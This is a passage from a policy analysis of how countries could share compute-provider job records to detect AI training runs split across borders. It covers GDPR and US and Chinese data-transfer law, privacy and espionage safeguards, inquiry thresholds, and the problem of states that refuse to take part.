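The case may not settle what the GDPR requires of new agreements. Belgium relies partly on Article 96, which preserves international agreements made before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the EU law then in force. A computing agreement would be too recent to qualify. The Brussels court's questions about Article 49 and the necessary safeguards would matter much more to such an agreement, but the court asks most of them only in case the FATCA agreement did not comply with the earlier law. If it did comply, the Court of Justice may never answer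 those questions.

National courts have also disagreed. France's highest administrative court upheld an equivalent agreement in 2019. The Brussels court found the French reasoning on proportionality too brief to rely on, partly because nobody had argued the point fully. It also noted that the French decision predated the 2022 Latvian ruling.

#### A possible exception for tax

Some governments want to change the law rather than wait. Germany insisted in March 2026 that automatic exchange of tax information with non-EU countries must remain possible under the GDPR, in comments recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). In April, Spain proposed amending Article 49. A June draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) slightly changed the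 article and included an explanatory passage stating that the public-interest exception covers periodic or automated exchanges under tax agreements. Member states would still have to provide appropriate safeguards.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Five days later, the leader of a group representing accidental Americans urged the European Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on systematic transfers would still apply, according to *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* (Pinner, 2026). Realtid's *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR* reports that Parliament's lead lawmaker on the package is aiming for a committee vote before February 2027.

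The governments want explicit wording, which suggests they don't trust the current exception to cover bulk exchange. The June wording applies only to tax, so it would not help computing authorities, who would need their own binding instrument or a similar amendment.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets, personal data and other confidential information they obtain in applying the Act. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

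Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the regulator that guarantees adequate protection. The Commission could then tell the authority in D whether a developer had notified it of a run.

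"Adequate" means something different here than in the GDPR. A confidentiality arrangement protects secrets, while an adequacy decision concerns people's data rights. A file that includes an owner's name therefore needs both the arrangement and one of the three GDPR routes.

The larger problem is that Article 78 concerns information that authorities already have. The AI Act does not make compute providers report jobs, so the Commission has no job records to share. A law requiring such reports would also have to specify who could receive them.

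### The United States

American law protects some company records that the GDPR does not. With certain exceptions, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits businesses that offer storage or processing services to the public from voluntarily giving records about their customers to US government bodies. The Act covers customers that are companies as well as individuals, and renting out chips appears to be a processing service.

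An agency can subpoena a customer's name, address, payment details and session times. For most other records, it needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order, and a judge will issue the order only if specific facts show that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. These procedures work for a known suspect but not for monthly reports on every large job, so Congress would probably have to authorise such reports explicitly.

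The prohibition on voluntary disclosure applies only to disclosures to American government bodies. A US provider could therefore tell a foreign authority a job's customer, dates and chip count, even though it could not volunteer the same record to the Commerce Department. It would have less freedom to disclose the content of customers' communications, and either kind of disclosure might still breach its contract or another country's law.

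The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid US orders for data, even if the data is stored abroad. If an American company runs the site in B, US investigators may be able to obtain its records without asking B's government. Under the EU's GDPR, however, a foreign order for personal data is not sufficient on its own unless it is based on an international agreement. The EU's Data Act has similar protections for non-personal data held by cloud companies.

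The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign investigators can send orders directly to US providers. The United Kingdom and Australia each have one. The orders must concern serious crime, which both agreements define as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and must target a specific person, account or other identifier. Investigators therefore could not use them to enforce a notification duty backed only by fines, or to search through all of a provider's customers.

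#### What the Commerce Department may disclose

US export-control law bars BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, from releasing to the public the information that companies give it in licence applications and mandatory reports, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The bar would cover the new monthly chip reports and customer information that BIS obtains from suppliers.

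The provision covers public release, so it does not clearly prevent BIS from sharing records confidentially with a foreign regulator. But a separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Officials would want a statute or a formal decision authorizing them to share customer records before they sent any to three other countries.

The US Constitution limits what the government can collect. The Supreme Court upheld reporting of large cash transactions in 1974, but in 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no opportunity to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019, a federal judge provisionally blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their hosts every month. A duty to report large computing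 jobs would be easier to defend if it had a high threshold, required little information and included a quick way to object.

### China

China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, covers records of any kind, so it applies to a company's job records. Under Article 36, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Companies face fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases and can lose their business licence. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same prohibition to personal data, and serious breaches of that law carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

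Some foreign AI regulators might not count as law-enforcement bodies, but with penalties like these, a Chinese provider is unlikely to risk sharing data with them. The authorities could also classify records of the country's largest computing jobs as "important data", which companies may send abroad only after a security assessment.

Both laws let the Chinese government handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An exchange in which providers report to the authority in their own country, and only authorities communicate across borders, would fit this system much better than direct requests to Chinese companies. American audit inspectors gained access through a comparable arrangement. China had long refused to let them examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, but it allowed inspections in Hong Kong after the two governments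 signed an agreement in 2022.

Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it would not obviously prevent a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia from giving Malaysian officials records it keeps locally.

### Surveillance of lawful research

Nearly all the jobs covered by an exchange would be lawful, so it would mostly monitor people and companies that had done nothing wrong. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify AI companies' activities, how they would keep the information secure, and whether exposing it to governments would violate privacy or commercial interests. A research group might reasonably worry that officials who disliked its work could see when it was training a model and with whom.

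Collecting less is the obvious safeguard, but it would make split runs harder to detect. If authorities took records only of jobs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could keep a run out of the pool by splitting it into about a tenth as many parts as a 10^24 threshold would require. If providers withheld owners' names until there was a match, authorities would have to link shell companies by hardware, dates and traffic, which produces far more false matches. Exempting universities would protect research even better, but it would hide their joint projects with companies.

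People also have a right to know what happens to their data, and Belgium's data-protection authority found that the finance ministry had not properly informed accidental Americans. Notifying customers individually after each match between job records would alert a dishonest developer. Providers could instead state in every large customer's contract that authorities receive and exchange these records. This would weaken detection little, because all large customers would get the same notice whether or not an authority suspected them.

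### Industrial espionage

A receiving government could pass job records to its own AI companies. Governments might also suspect that foreign providers were reporting on them. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of US providers could hurt those providers' sales abroad, including to public-sector customers.

Less precise records would be less useful to a rival, but they can also become useless to the authorities. If each of the four records showed only that a job used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, and the authorities could not tell whether the run had crossed the threshold. Rounding to the nearest 10^25 would work for this run, because each job would appear as 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the total would be between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^26. But figures that precise would also be useful to a competitor. Dates are easier to blur, because authorities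 who knew only the months could still see that parallel jobs overlapped.

A regulator's promise of secrecy may not bind its country's intelligence services. China's intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to support intelligence work, and European privacy campaigners worry about American surveillance powers for similar reasons. An authority could reduce this risk by letting foreign analysts read sensitive files on its own system without copying them. That would slow an investigation, and the analysts could not run their own comparisons on the data.

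The strictest safeguard is to keep untrustworthy states out. The June draft of the EU's data reforms contains a possible test. It would let companies that hold data from connected devices refuse to disclose trade secrets if there was a high risk of the secrets reaching countries whose laws are weak or, as the Council of the European Union adds, strong but poorly enforced. An exchange could judge applicants by the same standard. But if D failed the test and stopped contributing in response, the remaining three jobs would fall short of the threshold.

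### Use for other purposes

Even a government that doesn't spy might use the records for tax, immigration or trade policy. Some countries already see American rules on computing as serving American economic interests. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French government commission as saying that President Biden's AI order reinforced American dominance by slowing development elsewhere.

An agreement could limit use of the records to finding undeclared training runs and require the sender's consent for any other use, as financial intelligence units do. It could also require authorities to log every search and let an outside auditor inspect the logs. Officials who came across evidence of chip smuggling would then need consent to pass it on, and prosecutors might have to wait for consent from three countries before using the records in court. Governments that care mostly about export controls would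 also have less reason to join.

Deleting records early gives stronger protection, because officials cannot misuse data they no longer have. But it can also hide a split whose jobs run one after another. In the example where the four jobs run in sequence from January 2027, the job in A ends on 10 April. If A deleted its record six months later, the record would be gone before the job in D began on 28 October, and the other three would again be too small to count. A match in June would have given A a reason to keep the record if the customer was the same in all four countries, but A might never have had a reason if the customers were four shell companies.

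Authorities could reduce this problem by keeping the company's identifier, dates and FLOP for 18 months but deleting the owner's name after six, unless there was a match. The provider would keep proof of ownership for longer, as banks do, so that an authority with a good reason could ask for it again. Each request would delay the authority by a few days, and it could no longer search all the older records by owner.

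## What can be done about states that will not take part?

If country D stays out of the exchange, A, B and C can pool all their records and still miss the four-country run. D's absence hides only a quarter of the computation, but the other three jobs add up to about 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold of 10^26.

### Three reasons for staying out

A country with many data centres might profit from staying out by offering customers a privacy that its neighbours had given up, just as some financial centres gained deposits when others began to share account data. The Chinese companies that turned to data centres in Southeast Asia are only indirect evidence that customers would move for privacy, because they wanted chips rather than secrecy. But a state that stays out for money will probably weigh its earnings against what it could lose, so pressure may work.

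Other states may be willing to join but lack the staff, the secure systems or the laws to collect records. This should be easier to fix than the same problem in tax, because a country with five large data centres might have only a few dozen records a year. Penalties would achieve little with these states, but members could supply the form and the software, and lend an analyst.

A rival state may regard the records as intelligence, whether it sends or receives them. Technical help would not change that view, and pressure might make the state more suspicious.

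A state can have more than one of these reasons, and the United States, the most important host, may be the hardest to recruit. It does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard, and President Trump has said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI).

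### Asking questions at a lower total

Without D, the pool still contains the other three jobs, since each exceeds a collection threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but their total is too low for anyone to act on. Members could therefore agree on an inquiry threshold, a combined total above which they ask a customer whether its jobs belong to a larger training run. Crossing it would create no other duty.

The table applies this to the example run. It assumes the run still totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, on H100s at 40% utilisation, no matter how the developer divides it between D and the members.

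| Inquiry threshold | Share of the run that D must host to keep the rest below it | H100s in D | Rent for a lawful project that just reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 9% | 2,700 | $140 million |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 54% | 17,400 | $70 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 91% | 29,100 | $14 million |

If members act only at the legal threshold, a site in D with fewer than 3,000 H100s is enough to hide this run. If they act at half that threshold, D would have to host more than half of the run. With a lower inquiry threshold, the exchange therefore also needs fewer states to take part, because fewer countries can rent 17,400 H100s to one customer than can rent 2,700.

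The drawback is that authorities would question more lawful customers. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so the number of developers involved is not huge, but the threshold would also cover companies that rent chips only to run finished models. Where the law requires notification only above 10^26 FLOP, authorities would find no notification for a lawful run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to contact the developer. They could ask for the run's total compute, its sites and the model's origin, and make a false answer an offence.

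I would put the inquiry threshold at about 5 × 10^25.

At that inquiry threshold, the members would detect the example run without D's participation, and they would not question a customer until it had spent about $70 million. No inquiry threshold helps if nearly all of a run takes place in D.

### Asking about traffic to D

In a parallel split, the sites in A, B and C must exchange updates with the site in D, so members could open an inquiry whenever a large job has regular, unexplained traffic with a data centre in a non-participating state.

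The volume alone would rarely give such a job away. In the earlier example of a model with 671 billion parameters, a site in a low-communication run sends about 630 terabytes. Over 100 days, that is an average of

630 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 580 megabits a second

A single link of 100 gigabits a second could carry 170 times as much, and compression would shrink the traffic further. The traffic's destination is more informative than its volume, particularly if authorities ask only about jobs without a matching declaration. Suppose again that 100 of 2,000 jobs lack one, and that a fifth of those regularly exchange data with a non-participating state. Twenty authorities would then average one inquiry each a year. The one-fifth is a guess, but even if all 100 jobs had such traffic, the average would be five.

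Many customers will have a simple explanation for the traffic, such as backups or users in D. If a customer has none, the authorities know that D may be involved but not how much computing took place there. Traffic depends on the size of the model and the number of exchanges, and is a poor measure of how much computing the chips do between exchanges. The law could let authorities presume that a run has crossed 10^26 FLOP if the developer won't account for a linked job abroad. BIS already makes a similar presumption about data centres that won't answer questions about their customers.

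The traffic rule is weak against a sequential split, in which the only transfer may be one copy of the model, about 1.3 terabytes in this case. It is most useful when members host only a small part of a parallel run, because regulators can then question a job even though its total compute is low. The lower inquiry threshold works for both kinds of split. Neither remedy proves anything by itself, and both depend on the developer having staff or assets in a member state that can compel it to answer.

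### Where the computing is

How often members would need these remedies depends on how much computing is outside the exchange. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first systematic map, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It listed the cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres that a provider offers as one location) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22.

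The best chips were in fewer places. Eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered H100s, while the older A100 was available in the United States, China and 15 other places. The census counted regions rather than chips because providers keep chip numbers secret. It also left out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so the real concentration was probably greater than the census shows.

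In 2023, an exchange would have needed those 17 places to take part. If the EU had joined as one member and Hong Kong had counted as part of China, it would have needed 11 members: the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

The list soon became outdated. The census found no GPU regions in the United Arab Emirates and only one in Malaysia, with chips from 2017. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to either country, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for the Emirates when only certain pre-approved entities are involved.

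The Oxford group repeated its census in 2025 with more providers. The New York Times reported that the new census found AI data centres in 32 countries, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those that other organisations could use. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which includes private clusters, put about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total.

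Sales figures are a poor substitute for such counts. Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics. Most of the chips went straight to other countries.

Adding Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the Emirates to the 11 members from 2023 gives 16. A few others, such as Saudi Arabia and Norway, may also belong. An exchange would therefore need roughly 15 to 20 members, counting the EU as one, compared with 125 tax administrations in the Common Reporting Standard. This range rests on an estimate of who has the chips, and it will change as companies build new sites.

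Some members would matter more than others. On Epoch AI's figures, an exchange without the United States would miss about three-quarters of the computing capacity. Without China it would miss about 15%, much of which Chinese developers probably use themselves. Without Thailand it might miss very little, unless customers went there to avoid the exchange.

### What lists have achieved

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps a public "grey list" of countries that have weak controls against money laundering and have agreed to fix them. The list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors respond to it. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment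 Flows* (2016). Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The problems that led to listing may account for some of the losses in both studies.

Governments seem to respond to being listed. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing. The Emirates, which joined the list in March 2022, tightened supervision and left it in February 2024. That is encouraging because the Emirates also host computing, and an exchange would want them to take part. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and the tax studies found that enforcement mattered a great deal.

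Listing can also punish poor countries for lacking staff. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on countries with larger financial sectors and give the least developed countries more time. The body that keeps a computing list could likewise leave out countries without large data centres and offer help before naming any country.

The EU's blacklist of tax jurisdictions shows how politics can limit such a list. The first version, in December 2017, named 17 places. Within two months the EU had removed eight of them, including Panama, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, because they had promised reforms. Panama was back on the list in 2020. The EU does not assess its own member states for the list. It has never listed the United States, although it has listed American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. The European Parliament complained in 2021 that the listed places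 accounted for less than 2% of the tax revenue lost worldwide.

Lists therefore seem to work best on small and medium-sized economies that depend on foreign business. That describes many countries that host data centres, but not the United States or China.

### Conditions on chip supply

Control over chips gives more direct leverage than a list, because a data centre without chips earns nothing. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies says that lenders wait if an operator cannot say when its chips will arrive. He cites Malaysian data-centre deals that stalled even before the November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips.

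Within days of the rule, Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before the rule that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). The rule cannot have caused that announcement, although Malaysia may have expected something like it. The disclosures would give Malaysia an idea of each site's capacity, but it would still not know who rents the chips.

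The United States has attached conditions to chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires recipients to screen their customers and limits a chip's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. A supplier state can therefore make customer checks a condition of sale even in a rival state, though it then has to find out whether recipients carry them out.

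None of these conditions requires a country to exchange records with others. A supplier state could add that requirement, for example by licensing chips for large new sites only in countries that belong to the exchange. This would have the most influence over countries that are still building sites. Chips already installed in D would keep running, and the supplier would have less influence if D could buy good enough chips from China.

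#### What the US rule threatens

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will "consider" import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status for these countries in the US export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Separately, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five whose chip imports now require a licence.

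The summary does not define toleration or commit BIS to any of these measures. It also concerns evasion of an export control, so this threat would not apply to D if D kept out all restricted companies but collected no job records.

Still, a government that wants to avoid the accusation has a reason to find out who rents its chips, and the renter's identity is the hardest part of a job record to get right. The measures are too new for anyone to have assessed their effect.

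### Letting one state collect the records

One state could demand records from every company within its legal reach, wherever the machines are, instead of persuading D to join. The United States is the obvious candidate because it has authority over the American cloud companies, and its export rules apply to American chips in other companies' data centres, even when the chips are built into a foreign-made product, according to Morrison Foerster.

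The rule's customer checks are already a limited form of such collection because, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of them. Exporters must also warn the recipient that later giving restricted companies access above the set level would require BIS's permission.

If the United States extended this duty to job records, and all four providers in the example used American chips, one agency would receive the records of all four jobs in the same format. It could add up their compute and get the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP without a treaty, a matching protocol or D's consent. It could also start quickly, since a US agency can put an interim rule into force on the day it is published. The United States reached foreign banks in a similar way with FATCA, and other governments then built a wider exchange on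 the same idea.

Host states have good reasons to object. They would lose control over information about companies within their borders, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that states can contest foreign laws that reach into their territory. The United States would learn what everyone else was training, and the hosts would get no information about training in America in return. Some would suspect that American AI companies might benefit from the records.

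Companies could also face contradictory orders. China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies applying US restrictions on Huawei's chips might violate Chinese sanctions law, according to Okun and Viterale in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. They expect companies that do business with both countries to face a dilemma if China treats the new rule the same way. An operator in D with Chinese customers might then have to choose between its chip supply and those customers.

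Singapore has suggested something in between. Its prime minister said the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help with US checks on companies there, Head Topics reports. He also said the government tracks how data centres in Singapore deploy their advanced chips. Such an arrangement keeps the host's officials involved and limits foreign inspectors to particular sites, but it works case by case, so someone must already have a reason to check.

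A check may not resolve suspicions either. The same report says US officials visited the Singapore-based company Megaspeed in June 2025. Okun and Viterale write that more than a year later, US authorities still suspected the company of smuggling controlled chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Hosts might accept American collection more readily if they got something in return, such as every record from their own territory and an alert whenever a run carried out partly there crossed the threshold. The arrangement would then resemble the central body described earlier, but its main weakness is that one government would own it. In 2025 the United States revoked its plan for reports on large training runs, and if it lost interest again, every other country would lose the data too.

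### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two largest hosts, have begun to talk about AI, but not about computing records. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). It is unclear whether the dialogue has met or the channel is working.

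Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi calling for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

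The talks are tied to a fragile trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An earlier bargain suggests how hard it is to put pressure on China. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The rule had extended export restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Rules on job records could be traded in the same way.

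#### A minimal exchange

Rivals might accept an exchange that involves no job records. Each government could notify the other when a private developer on its territory expected to exceed a very high threshold, such as 10^27 FLOP. The notice would give only the month and approximate size, not the company, site or chips. This approach has military precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of certain ballistic missile launches, and China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009.

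Such notices would give each government an office that handles messages about training runs, though they would not reveal a concealed split run. That office could also answer a narrow question: "A large job here is exchanging data with this data centre of yours. Has anyone declared a run that explains it?" It could only say yes, say no or refuse to answer. If D in the example were China, both sides would learn from a "no" that a developer might be hiding from them, and each could investigate its own part.

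This covers the one situation in which the two governments' interests clearly coincide, which is when a private developer deceives them both. A government protecting its own developer could answer "yes", and the other government couldn't check.

China might refuse even this. The question would reveal which of its data centres the United States was watching, and the answer could help confirm where restricted chips were. Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries would risk even more from an exchange, because under the November rule a record of a large rental could be evidence of a violation. China would want the United States to promise not to use the answers for export controls, but it would have little reason to trust that promise.

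The United States might refuse because notices would help China track American developers' progress. Domestic politics would also make agreement harder. Okun and Viterale write that November's midterm elections strengthened members of Congress who favour a tougher line on China, and that four chip-security bills await a vote. Each side might suspect the other of leaving out military projects, though the exchange would probably exempt those anyway.

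If China stays out, the other members would still have records of Chinese developers' computing jobs in Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates, as long as those countries take part. If the United States stays out, the members could not see what was running on most of the world's computing capacity. The European Commission would still receive notifications for large American models meant for the EU market, but it would have no job records from the United States to check them against.
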